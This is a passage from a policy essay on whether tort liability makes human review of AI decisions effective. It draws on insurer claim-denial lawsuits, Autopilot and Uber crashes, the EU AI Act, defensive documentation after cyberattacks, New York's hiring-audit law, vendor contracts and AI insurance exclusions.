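The evidence on explainability has a larger gap, because none of these experiments varied whether the AI gave reasons. Participants learned what the AI had recommended and sometimes how often it was wrong. Reasons could make a jury either more or less likely to blame someone who overrode the AI. A radiologist who dismissed an alert that pointed to the exact spot of the bleeding might look more careless than one who dismissed an alert that gave only a score. But if the alert had pointed to an old scar, she could show the jury why she had not believed it.

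## Does liability produce human review that works?

The radiologists in those stories had the training to read a brain scan and enough time to do it, but many people who check AI decisions have neither. Employing someone who will catch the mistakes costs a company far more than putting a person's name on each decision. Lawsuits and new laws have so far dealt mainly with whether a person made the decision, and there is little evidence that they have made reviewers better at finding errors.

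### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a hospital asks a nurse to review the output of a sepsis alarm. She needs time to look at each patient, information beyond the score, the skill to recognise a wrong score, and the authority to overrule it. If she has ten minutes and the full chart but needs a manager's permission to call a doctor, her review may come too late to help the patient.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) reach a similar list in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* by asking when a person can reduce a risk. The overseer must be able to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, and control her own actions, which includes staying alert. She must also want to do the job properly. A reviewer with plenty of time and authority will still approve everything if her employer rewards her for agreeing with the software.

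Expertise only partly protects reviewers from wrong AI suggestions. In a 2023 study of mammograms by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 27 radiologists received suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The least experienced chose the right rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 percent and about 46 percent.

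Reviewers can also make good decisions worse. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana et al., 2026) cites a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of over a hundred studies, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Combining the two tended to help when the person was better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. This is a demanding comparison, since a doctor with AI can outperform a doctor without it and still do worse than the AI alone. But the finding suggests that adding a reviewer to a very accurate system may reduce its accuracy.

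### The 1.2-second review

Cigna, a US health insurer, uses a process called PxDx to check medical bills. Patients who sued in 2023 allege that it compares each treatment with preset criteria and lets Cigna's doctors reject mismatches in batches, without opening a patient's file. They rely on an investigation by ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, which reported that Cigna's doctors had rejected over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the report "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

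At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they take 25,000 hours, enough to occupy about 70 doctors full time for the two months. At $150 an hour for a doctor, the quick reviews cost $15,000 and the longer ones $3.75 million. An insurer that considers only money would pay for the longer reviews only if they saved it more than the difference, in lawsuits or otherwise.

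If the allegations are true, an explainable system did these patients little good. Anyone can understand a rule that rejects an ultrasound because the diagnosis on the bill isn't on a list. Cigna (2025) even denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". The patients complain that no doctor considered whether the rule made sense for them.

In March 2025 the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue. Its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) ruled that three of the six plaintiffs could not challenge the use of PxDx because Cigna had produced evidence that it never used PxDx on their claims. Cigna said it sends a separate letter after each PxDx denial, and those three had received none. Another plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, had received a letter mentioning PxDx but alleges that he learned what Cigna was doing only from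 ProPublica's article. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that the judge also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for the denied benefits themselves, but allowed them to amend those claims.

The main remaining claim is that Cigna broke its duty to run the plans according to their terms, which promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) reports that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages by August 2026, and proposes that the plaintiffs ask in late October for permission to sue on behalf of all affected patients.

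### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of stay

The case against UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, concerns a tool called nH Predict. The tool compares a patient recovering from a serious illness or injury with similar past patients to estimate how much care she will need. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Potter is a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry.

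The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors and required staff to follow the tool or risk losing their jobs. Potter adds that internal documents obtained by the news site STAT set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the predicted length. The complaint also alleges that over 90 percent of appealed denials were reversed.

The 90 percent figure covers only the denials that patients appealed, though news reports often call it an error rate. The complaint also says only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. At that rate, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and about 180 reversals, with no information about the other 99,800. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Still, an insurer that saw nine in ten appeals succeed would have had good reason to examine a sample of the denials that weren't appealed.

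UnitedHealth Group disputes the central allegation. It says in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that only doctors deny care, after looking at each patient individually and without relying on nH Predict. Its subsidiary naviHealth employs about 122 of these doctors and about 2,000 care coordinators, who can approve care but not refuse it. The coordinators use the tool to plan a patient's discharge and to help decide when to review whether the patient still needs to stay. Even on this account, the tool may influence denials, because an earlier review gives the insurer an earlier chance to stop paying.

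Before anyone tested these allegations, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed five of the seven claims, including negligence per se, because the federal Medicare Act overrides state law on these plans. Two contract claims survived. UnitedHealth's documents had told patients that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make the decisions, so the court can ask whether they did. Like the Cigna case, this one is therefore no longer about whether the insurer took reasonable care, and an insurer that had promised less might have faced no claim.

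The court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) shows more clearly how to test human review. The magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement, how much money the company expected to save, and what its internal AI Review Board said about the tool. UnitedHealth must also produce performance, pay and disciplinary records for the staff who recommend how much care patients get. It does not have to produce the source code, data or medical guidelines behind the tool, because the judge did not consider them relevant to a claim that the company broke a promise.

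The table lists what the two groups of plaintiffs allege and the kinds of records that could settle the matter. None of these records requires interpreting a model.

| What a reviewer needs | Allegation | Records that could confirm or refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim | Computer logs of each review |
| Information | Cigna's doctors did not open patients' files | Records of who opened which file |
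| Competence | PxDx decided in place of a doctor qualified to judge the treatment | Reviewers' specialties and training |
| Authority | UnitedHealth's staff had to follow nH Predict | Instructions and disciplinary records |
| A reason to check | naviHealth told staff to stay close to the predicted stay | Targets, bonuses and appraisals |

No court has yet decided whether any of this happened. The Minnesota court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent other patients. Under that schedule, the case should be ready for trial in December 2027, four years after it began.

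### What insurers and states changed

UnitedHealth says that since May 2023 its coordinators have not used nH Predict when reviewing requests for care in advance. The lawsuit began that November, so it can't have caused the change, although the company may have expected to be sued. Two more likely causes are STAT's first investigation, published in March 2023, and an April rule from the federal agency that runs Medicare, which required insurers to base these decisions on each patient's circumstances.

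In June 2025 dozens of insurers, including UnitedHealth and Cigna, jointly pledged to reform advance approval. Among other things, they committed to continue having medical professionals review every request refused on clinical grounds. The insurers said they were already doing this, so that commitment offered patients nothing new.

Several states have passed laws about who may refuse care:

- **California.** Since January 2025, an AI tool may not refuse care as medically unnecessary. A doctor or other licensed professional competent in the clinical issues must decide, and the tool may not rely only on data about groups of patients.
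- **Texas.** Since September 2025, reviewers may not use an automated system to make any part of a decision to refuse care.
- **Arizona.** Since July 2026, a medical director must personally review each refusal and may not rely solely on someone else's recommendation.

Arizona's law comes closest to mandating real review, because it requires independent judgement as well as a signature. But none of the three laws sets a minimum review time or requires insurers to measure how often reviewers catch mistakes. Even before its new law, California required a competent, licensed professional to make these refusals, and the Cigna plaintiffs are suing partly under that older rule. If a doctor can comply in 1.2 seconds, the new wording may not make reviews much longer.

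Many patients also fall outside the state laws. These laws generally don't govern the Medicare plans in the UnitedHealth case, for the same reason that most of the lawsuit failed, and federal law exempts many employers' health plans from state regulation.

### The driver who is supposed to be watching

A driver using a partly automated car is a human reviewer with a second or two to catch each error. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver must stay ready to take over. While McGee was reaching down for a phone he had dropped, the car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who had been standing beside it.

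In *Benavides v. Tesla*, Angulo and her family argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, did too little to make sure they were watching, and encouraged them to trust it too much. McGee testified that he had expected the car to brake for an obstacle. Tesla blamed McGee, whose foot on the accelerator had overridden the car's control of its speed.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found that Autopilot had a defective design and that Tesla had failed to warn of its dangers. It assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee, who had already settled, and 33 percent to Tesla. The victims' losses came to $129 million, and Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, so Tesla owed about $243 million in total, nearly twice the victims' losses.

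A maker therefore can't assume that a human supervisor's bad behavior will free it from liability. If drivers predictably look away from the road when a car usually drives well, the maker can design for that danger by having the car track their eyes or refuse to operate on unsuitable roads. But the jury didn't say which of Tesla's choices made the design defective, so the verdict gives other carmakers no precise standard. It also doesn't bind other juries, and two California juries sided with Tesla in Autopilot cases in 2023.

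In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said it would appeal, so a higher court could still reduce the award or reverse the verdict.

Tesla's largest known change to driver supervision came before the verdict. In December 2023, the company recalled about two million US cars to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers, after a long investigation by the federal road safety regulator. The regulator opened a second investigation four months later because Autopilot crashes had continued. Lawsuits over Autopilot were already pending in 2023 and may have added to the pressure, but the recall followed from the regulator's findings.

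### Taking the blame for the machine

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, describes how people blame the nearest human operator for the failure of an automated system that the operator had little control over. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. McGee's defenders might say he was in this position, though his critics might say he avoided it.

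A common example is a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Federal investigators found that the car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking and had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The remaining operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide and decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable. She pleaded guilty to a lesser offence in 2023 and received probation.

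In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin sees the Uber operator's distraction as a predictable result of her job, because people who watch a mostly reliable system gradually stop noticing when something goes wrong. This helps explain her behaviour but doesn't fully excuse it, since she could have left her phone alone. But Uber could have predicted that some operators would use their phones.

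The example also shows a limit to Elish's argument as an account of tort law. Uber reached a settlement with Herzberg's family, as Htin notes, and an employer usually pays for its employees' carelessness at work. The human reviewer is more likely to lose a job, a licence or her liberty than to pay the damages. A company that wants to avoid paying therefore gains little by blaming its own employee. It gains more by blaming a reviewer it doesn't employ, such as the driver in Tesla's case or the doctor in the alarm developer's.

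Ben Green makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and found that they relied on people to catch errors without evidence that people could. In passages that Wilson and colleagues quote, Green argues that such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government" and let agencies escape responsibility for the harm that results. An agency might reject a risk score as too inaccurate to use on its own, then adopt it because an official will check each result. If the official nearly always agrees with the score, the agency is in effect relying on the score alone.

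Courts could create the same problem if they treated the presence of a reviewer as proof of care. Mock jurors were lenient towards a radiologist who read a scan twice and missed the bleed both times, which suggests that this is a real danger. Green would instead require agencies to show, before they adopt a tool, that it suits the task and that people can oversee it in practice.

### Designing a job that a person can do

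Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price accept much of this criticism but think the law can respond by being clearer about what the person is there to do. *Humans in the Loop* (2023) notes that a person might be there to correct errors, take over in an emergency, slow a process down, treat people with dignity or take responsibility. These jobs need different skills and working conditions. For example, a clerk may listen sympathetically to a rejected patient without knowing whether the rejection was medically sound.

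Slowing people down can make them think. Htin gives the example of a judge who must write down reasons for a sentence before seeing an algorithm's risk score. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Buçinca and colleagues found that people who had to decide first, wait for the AI's advice or ask for it relied less on wrong advice than people who simply received it with an explanation. Participants liked the more demanding designs least, so a company that sells software to busy doctors has a commercial reason to leave them out.

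In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) extend the idea from one reviewer to a whole organisation. They define oversight as deliberate work by people with assigned roles, and judge it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They divide the work into at least three layers. Someone corrects individual outputs as they appear, someone else studies results over time and changes the system, and a compliance officer enforces legal and contractual duties.

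The second layer matters most for an insurer, because a colleague who reads the monthly totals can see that nine in ten appeals are succeeding, while a doctor who handles one claim at a time can't. The framework also covers cases in which the human takes over when the AI reaches its limits, as Tesla expected McGee to do, and requires that person to know enough about the situation to take over safely. But it is a template for designing oversight, and it lists many questions that researchers still need to answer about whether such arrangements work.

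### Do people check more carefully if they have to answer for the result?

Deterrence depends partly on reviewers or their managers responding to the prospect of blame. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with students doing a simulated flying task. A computer aid monitored the instruments but sometimes missed a problem or gave a wrong instruction. Students could catch these errors by checking the instruments themselves. Only some of the students expected to have to justify a particular aspect of their performance afterwards.

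Students who were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors of both kinds. Holding students accountable for responding quickly, or for keeping the simulated aircraft on target, did not reduce errors. An insurer that questions its doctors about how many claims they clear in an hour is therefore unlikely to see fewer errors.

In a 1998 experiment with 25 airline pilots, however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling pilots they would be accountable made no clear difference to how much they checked the automation or how many errors they made. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. Professionals may feel accountable without being told. If so, the threat of a lawsuit adds little to a conscientious doctor's care.

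*Check the Box!* (Kupfer et al., 2023), a newer study involving AI advice, is also discouraging. Participants chose job applicants using an AI's recommendations. Kupfer and colleagues reminded one group that they were responsible for the decision, told another that the system could make errors, and gave a third only general information. The group warned about errors checked the applicants' details more thoroughly, but the group reminded of its responsibility did not. Participants who checked more also chose better applicants. If this holds elsewhere, a hospital would do more good by showing doctors examples of the alarm's mistakes than by reminding them that they could be sued.

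A lawsuit is a weaker prompt than the interviews the students expected, because it comes years later, if at all, and usually only after someone has been hurt. A 1999 review of accountability research by Lerner and Tetlock found that people think more carefully when they expect to explain how they reached a decision, and that being judged only on the outcome can make their decisions worse. Negligence law in principle judges conduct, but a reviewer who hears only about cases that ended badly may conclude that it judges outcomes. None of these experiments tested the threat of damages.

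### When the law requires the impossible

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't mention time, though "support" might cover it.

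Laux and Ruschemeier find the duties badly divided. The developer must enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, but much of that bias comes from conditions at the deployer, such as how it organises and motivates its staff. Awareness also doesn't stop someone from relying on the machine too much. The duty is hard to enforce as well, because proving that an overseer trusted the machine too much requires knowing the right decision, which is unknown in many cases.

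Htin makes the more radical objection that when regulators require a task people can't reliably perform, "they are effectively mandating a breach of duty", and the overseer becomes a wrongdoer simply by doing the job. For example, a doctor can't verify an AI that finds tumours from patterns no human eye can see, so a law requiring her to verify it would put her in breach every day.

This overstates the law. Articles 14 and 26 place their duties on companies, not on the individual overseer. As Selbst argues, missing an error that no careful doctor could catch is normally not negligent. Htin acknowledges this elsewhere in the same article, noting that an infinite burden of checking may mean that nobody was negligent. The more likely injustice is that a court, knowing how the case ended, will believe the error was easier to spot than it was.

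Read literally, Article 14 should put the most pressure on the developer. If nobody can effectively oversee a high-risk system, its developer has not met the requirement, even if someone is appointed to oversee it. Once the rule applies to medical devices, that failure could trigger the EU's presumption of a defect. The developer of the sepsis alarm would then have another reason to send borderline patients to a nurse, who can examine them even though she can't check the alarm's calculation.

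## Do firms protect themselves with paperwork, contracts and insurance instead?

A nurse who checks borderline patients costs a hospital money every night. A written AI policy, a favourable contract and an insurance policy usually cost less, and each can reduce what the hospital expects to pay for injuries without preventing any.

### Telling a useful record from a defensive one

Motives are hard to observe, and one log can serve both safety and the company's legal defence, so defensive documentation is easier to recognise from the record itself than from the writer's motives. A record is mostly defensive if the hospital would not have written it down had the news been bad, or if it doesn't reach anyone who can change the alarm or the way staff use it.

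US bank supervisors apply a similar idea to lending models. Under their guidance, O'Shaughnessy explains, banks should document design choices, data and assumptions, and make "effective challenge" possible. The challengers need to be independent, expert enough to find faults, and influential enough to get them corrected.

| Record | Useful version | Defensive version |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Stores each score and its inputs, and an analyst studies the misses every month | Stores only that a doctor clicked "reviewed" |
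| Test results | Show misses by age, sex and medication | Show overall accuracy in the most flattering test |
| Incident review | Gives the cause, the fix and a deadline | A lawyer hears the cause by telephone |
| Policy | Gives nurses time and authority to overrule the alarm | Tells staff to "exercise independent judgement" |

The defensive version can be cheaper even when the useful one would save patients. Suppose a family is suing the invented hospital for $1 million over a missed case and has a 20 percent chance of winning. An engineer could write a report that traces such misses to a heart medication, which would lead to a fix that prevents four serious injuries a year. The hospital expected to pay $10,000 per injured patient in the first example, so the fix would save it $40,000 a year. But if the family's lawyer obtains the report and the family's chance of winning rises to 60 percent,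 the hospital's expected loss in the lawsuit rises by $400,000.

The engineer could explain the problem aloud instead. If staff remember enough to prevent only two of the four injuries, two more patients a year suffer serious harm, and the hospital gives up $20,000 a year but avoids the $400,000.

### What lawyers did after cyberattacks

The best evidence that companies behave this way comes from computer security. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) studied how US companies investigate cyberattacks. They conducted 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others.

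Companies have lawyers run these investigations because of legal privilege. Attorney-client privilege protects communications made to get legal advice, and work-product protection covers material people prepare because they expect a lawsuit. If a lawyer hires the investigators, the company can argue that one of these protections covers their findings. That argument is much weaker if the security firm reports directly to the company's IT staff.

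Courts don't always accept the argument. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a breach, and many lawyers responded by avoiding written reports. None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged a final written report, and about half normally told investigators not to write one. One explained that when opponents ask for the report, "it's much easier to just say 'I'm sorry, we don't have one.'" Another estimated that about 75 percent of cases produced a written report before the ruling, and that over 75 percent now do not.

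When investigators did write reports, lawyers edited them closely. One lawyer asked for no adjectives or adverbs. Several wanted no security recommendations, because a client that adopted three of nine suggestions might suffer another attack that one of the other six would have stopped. Many lawyers preferred to hire a security firm that had never worked for the client, since this made the investigation look more like legal work. But the new firm then had to learn the network during the attack.

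Investigators thought companies lost a good deal when findings were delivered orally instead of in writing. Staff who heard the findings might leave before anyone acted on them, and a list of 7,000 internet addresses to block is of little use read aloud. IT departments had no document to support their requests for money. Favourable findings were more likely to be written down, so companies kept the poorest records of the incidents they most needed to learn from. Many lawyers replied that oral advice was enough, but several of their colleagues disagreed.

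The interviews cannot show how common each practice is nationally, or that companies without reports later suffered more attacks. But they are hard to dismiss, because the researchers spoke to lawyers from 70 percent of the law firms that work with more than two major cyber insurers, and the lawyers were describing their own conduct.

A company can learn from a cyberattack and still protect itself legally by running two separate investigations. After hackers stole 41 million payment card numbers from Target in 2013, the retailer ran one investigation to understand the attack and another for its lawyers, and a court let it keep the second confidential. *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2022) calls this approach costly and inefficient for many companies. Most lawyers interviewed later said it was uncommon.

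### Would an AI failure produce the same silence?

US privilege rules are the same whether a hacker or a faulty alarm caused the harm. A hospital that learns of a serious AI error and expects a lawsuit therefore has the same reason as a hacked company to call a lawyer first and avoid putting the findings in writing.

The parallel is weaker before anyone has been hurt, which is when most of the useful evidence about an AI system is created. Courts seldom treat routine checks as privileged. After its 2015 breach, the health insurer Premera tried to withhold technology audits from 2013 and 2014, but the court refused because the audits were ordinary business. Courts would probably treat a developer's tests of its alarm the same way.

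Lawyers in the cybersecurity study knew this, and some tried to tone down early audits. One told a security firm to leave an alarming assessment in draft. But most people interviewed thought that companies would keep looking for weaknesses, because preventing an attack mattered more to them than avoiding an awkward document. Companies may weigh this differently for AI, because a cyberattack hurts the company itself, whereas a missed case of sepsis mainly hurts the patient.

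American hospitals also have legal protections for candour that most hacked companies lack. A 2005 federal law protects certain safety reports that hospitals prepare for specialist patient safety organisations, and most states protect doctors' reviews of one another's work. Staff can therefore write down why an alarm failed without a lawyer controlling the wording. The patient's family usually can't see the review but can still obtain the medical record.

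There is little evidence about AI itself, and there seems to be no comparable set of interviews with lawyers who handle AI failures. In 2025, Babic and colleagues examined reports of harm and malfunction involving about 950 AI medical devices. They concluded that the US reporting system could not properly assess the devices' safety, but their study doesn't show that fear of lawsuits was the reason. The doctors who hesitated to use a feedback box are more direct evidence of such fear, but only a few of them mentioned it.

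Auditors may also have better tools for producing reports than for getting problems fixed. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) catalogued 390 AI audit tools and interviewed 35 practitioners. They found many tools for setting standards and evaluating systems, but only 45 for discovering harms. Tools for communicating results and pressing for change were also much less common. The researchers warn that internal audits can end in "audit washing", or false assurance.

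### How much does fear of lawsuits change behaviour?

Doctors have practised defensively for decades, and research on them is a useful check on alarming claims made in interviews. In a 2003 survey by Studdert and colleagues, 93 percent of 824 Pennsylvania specialists in high-risk fields said they practised defensive medicine, for example by ordering unnecessary scans.

The effect on spending looks much smaller. Kessler and McClellan (1996) studied elderly patients with serious heart disease and found that state laws directly limiting malpractice liability cut hospital spending by 5 to 9 percent, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. Frakes and Gruber (2019) used a rule that bars active-duty members of the US military, but not their families, from suing over care in military hospitals. Immunity from suit reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5 percent without measurable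 harm to patients. Paik, Black and Hyman (2017) studied nine states that capped damages between 2002 and 2005 and found no clear change in hospital spending, while Medicare's spending on doctors' and outpatient services rose by about 4 percent.

So nearly every doctor can report defensive habits even when liability changes the total amount of care by only a few percent or not at all. The same may be true of AI. A radiologist who says she always orders another scan when the software disagrees with her may be describing her most memorable cases. But 5 percent of hospital spending with no visible benefit is still a great deal of money, and in those studies liability did little to improve safety.

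### Policies as proof of good behaviour

Companies can also adopt procedures that look like compliance but do little else. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied this in employment discrimination law. Congress banned discrimination without specifying what employers had to do, so some employers created anti-discrimination policies, complaint procedures and special offices. Others copied them, and personnel managers and lawyers came to treat these measures as signs of a fair workplace. Edelman and colleagues (2011) analysed 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to such measures without asking whether they worked.

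"Reasonable care" in AI is just as vague, so companies have similar room to define it. A hospital might set up an AI committee, adopt a policy and require annual training, and a court might accept these steps as reasonable care even if nobody ever counts the cases the alarm misses.

Symbolic measures can still have effects if someone is responsible for results. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) followed 708 American workplaces over three decades. Diversity training did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management, but making particular people or committees responsible for diversity produced the broadest gains. By analogy, the hospital's committee is more useful if its chair must explain each month why the alarm missed patients.

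### New York's missing audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, post the results and tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool passes 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 35/50, or 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests a problem. The city sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool, but any woman it rejects can then use that ratio as evidence in a discrimination claim.

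For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and each employer decides whether its own tools do, so the other employers had not necessarily broken it. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

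The published results were suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors told researchers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool.

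Staying silent can make financial sense because the fine for a continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more. Applicants also can't sue under the city's law, and the city depended on complaints to find violations. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the city had taken no enforcement action by September 2024 and that some employers had backed away from the tools altogether.

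In December 2025, New York State's comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that city officials had found one problem among 32 companies, while state auditors found 17 possible violations at the same companies. According to the comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), officials struggled most where employers hadn't disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit, so an employer that published nothing was harder to catch than one that published an incomplete report.

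This evidence concerns discrimination law, not tort, and nobody can prove that the missing audits were bad. But the public heard the good news and little of the bad, as the cybersecurity interviews would lead one to expect.

### When the file helps the victim

Defenders of liability can answer that a company cannot easily limit its records to those that help it. It needs evidence of testing to show that it was careful, and it has to commission the tests before it knows the results. Bad results are then hard to conceal. Premera had to hand over its audits, and the judge in the UnitedHealth case ordered the company to produce what its AI Review Board had said about nH Predict. A developer with no records also has trouble defending itself, and EU courts can presume a defect if a developer withholds evidence they ordered it to disclose.

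Companies can learn from an audit even when they undergo it grudgingly. *Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 people involved in New York's audits, describes clients who at first insisted they must have supplied the wrong data, then despaired, and finally accepted the result. One auditor said some clients shared as little data as possible until the first results revealed a problem, and then gave full access. Another said the audit gave clients a single document describing their AI system, which they had not had before.

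The best support for this argument comes from hospitals. The law professor Joanna Schwartz surveyed and interviewed more than 400 people who manage risk, claims and quality in American healthcare. She reported in 2013 that hospitals had become more open with patients about mistakes despite the threat of malpractice suits, and that many used the suits to find errors their reporting systems had missed. The respondents were describing their own departments, so their answers are probably somewhat optimistic.

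The hospital and cybersecurity findings may both be right. A hospital faces malpractice claims every year and treats similar patients every day, so it has departments whose job is to learn from errors, and statutes protect some of what those departments write. A company that suffers one serious cyberattack hires a lawyer for a few weeks. A hospital could include its sepsis alarm in its existing reviews, but a small firm that uses a hiring tool probably has no such reviews.

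The argument also depends on someone running an honest test. One auditor in New York said it would be easy to pick the rows of a client's data that gave "stellar results". Another described a client that had no data on applicants' sex and assumed that half were women.

### Contracts that move the loss

Developers can use contracts to reduce their exposure to liability before a system is installed. Tschider (2024) argues in *Humans Outside the Loop* that contract terms distance the companies that create AI from the harm it causes. A liability cap limits what a developer must pay its customer. A warranty disclaimer removes promises the law would otherwise read into the sale, such as that the product is fit for its ordinary use. Under an indemnity, one side agrees to cover the other's losses, so a hospital might have to reimburse the developer when a patient sues the developer. Tschider adds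 that such terms can make customers responsible for supervising systems they do not and cannot understand.

The contract-analysis company TermScout found that 88 percent of AI vendors capped their liability in their contracts, according to a 2025 article by the lawyer Olga Mack for Stanford's CodeX centre. Ordinary software contracts often contain caps too, so the figure doesn't show that AI companies protect themselves more than other software companies do.

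Suppose the hospital pays $100,000 a year for its alarm, and the contract caps the developer's total liability at one year's fees. If ten patients win $1 million each from the hospital, it pays $10 million and recovers at most $100,000 from the developer. If the developer could have prevented half of these injuries by spending $500,000 on reliable explanations, doing so would have saved the hospital $5 million but would not have reduced the developer's liability, which reaches the cap either way.

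In principle the hospital could solve this by paying the developer for the explanations, since it now bears the loss. That works if the hospital can tell whether the explanations are faithful and is a big enough customer to negotiate. It also has to expect claims, and because most families never sue, it may not offer much.

The contract doesn't bind the patient, who can still sue the developer. The EU's product liability directive also bars contract terms that limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person. But it leaves businesses largely free to divide the damages among themselves afterwards. If the hospital has agreed to reimburse the developer, the developer can lose in court and still have little reason to change the alarm.

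Contracts can also prevent people from getting explanations. In *Auditing Work*, auditors in New York said that non-disclosure agreements between employers and software vendors blocked access to the data they needed. The city had made employers responsible for the audits because most vendors were outside its jurisdiction, so the company responsible for an audit often didn't have the data. One auditor had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get it. A hospital that wants to investigate its alarm would do well to have its contract guarantee access to logs and test results.

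### Insurers write AI out, and back in

In the past, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so customers had what insurers call "silent" cover. A policy that paid for injuries in general might pay for one that a chatbot caused.

Some insurers have begun to introduce AI exclusions. In 2025 Berkley introduced what it called an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies covering company directors, professional errors and the management of employee benefits. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the exclusion removes cover for using or developing AI, for failing to notice AI-generated content from others, and for the customer's own AI policies and procedures. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG and Great American had also asked US regulators to approve AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use its own.

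In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, whose standard forms many US insurers use, added optional exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies. The broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation. The law firm Jones Day (2026) told policyholders that insurers may adopt the exclusions widely, but that cyber or property insurance may still cover some AI losses.

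Nobody seems to know how many policies contain these exclusions. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that most insurers were still silent on AI. By November, exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Some British insurers are instead stating explicitly that their policies cover AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

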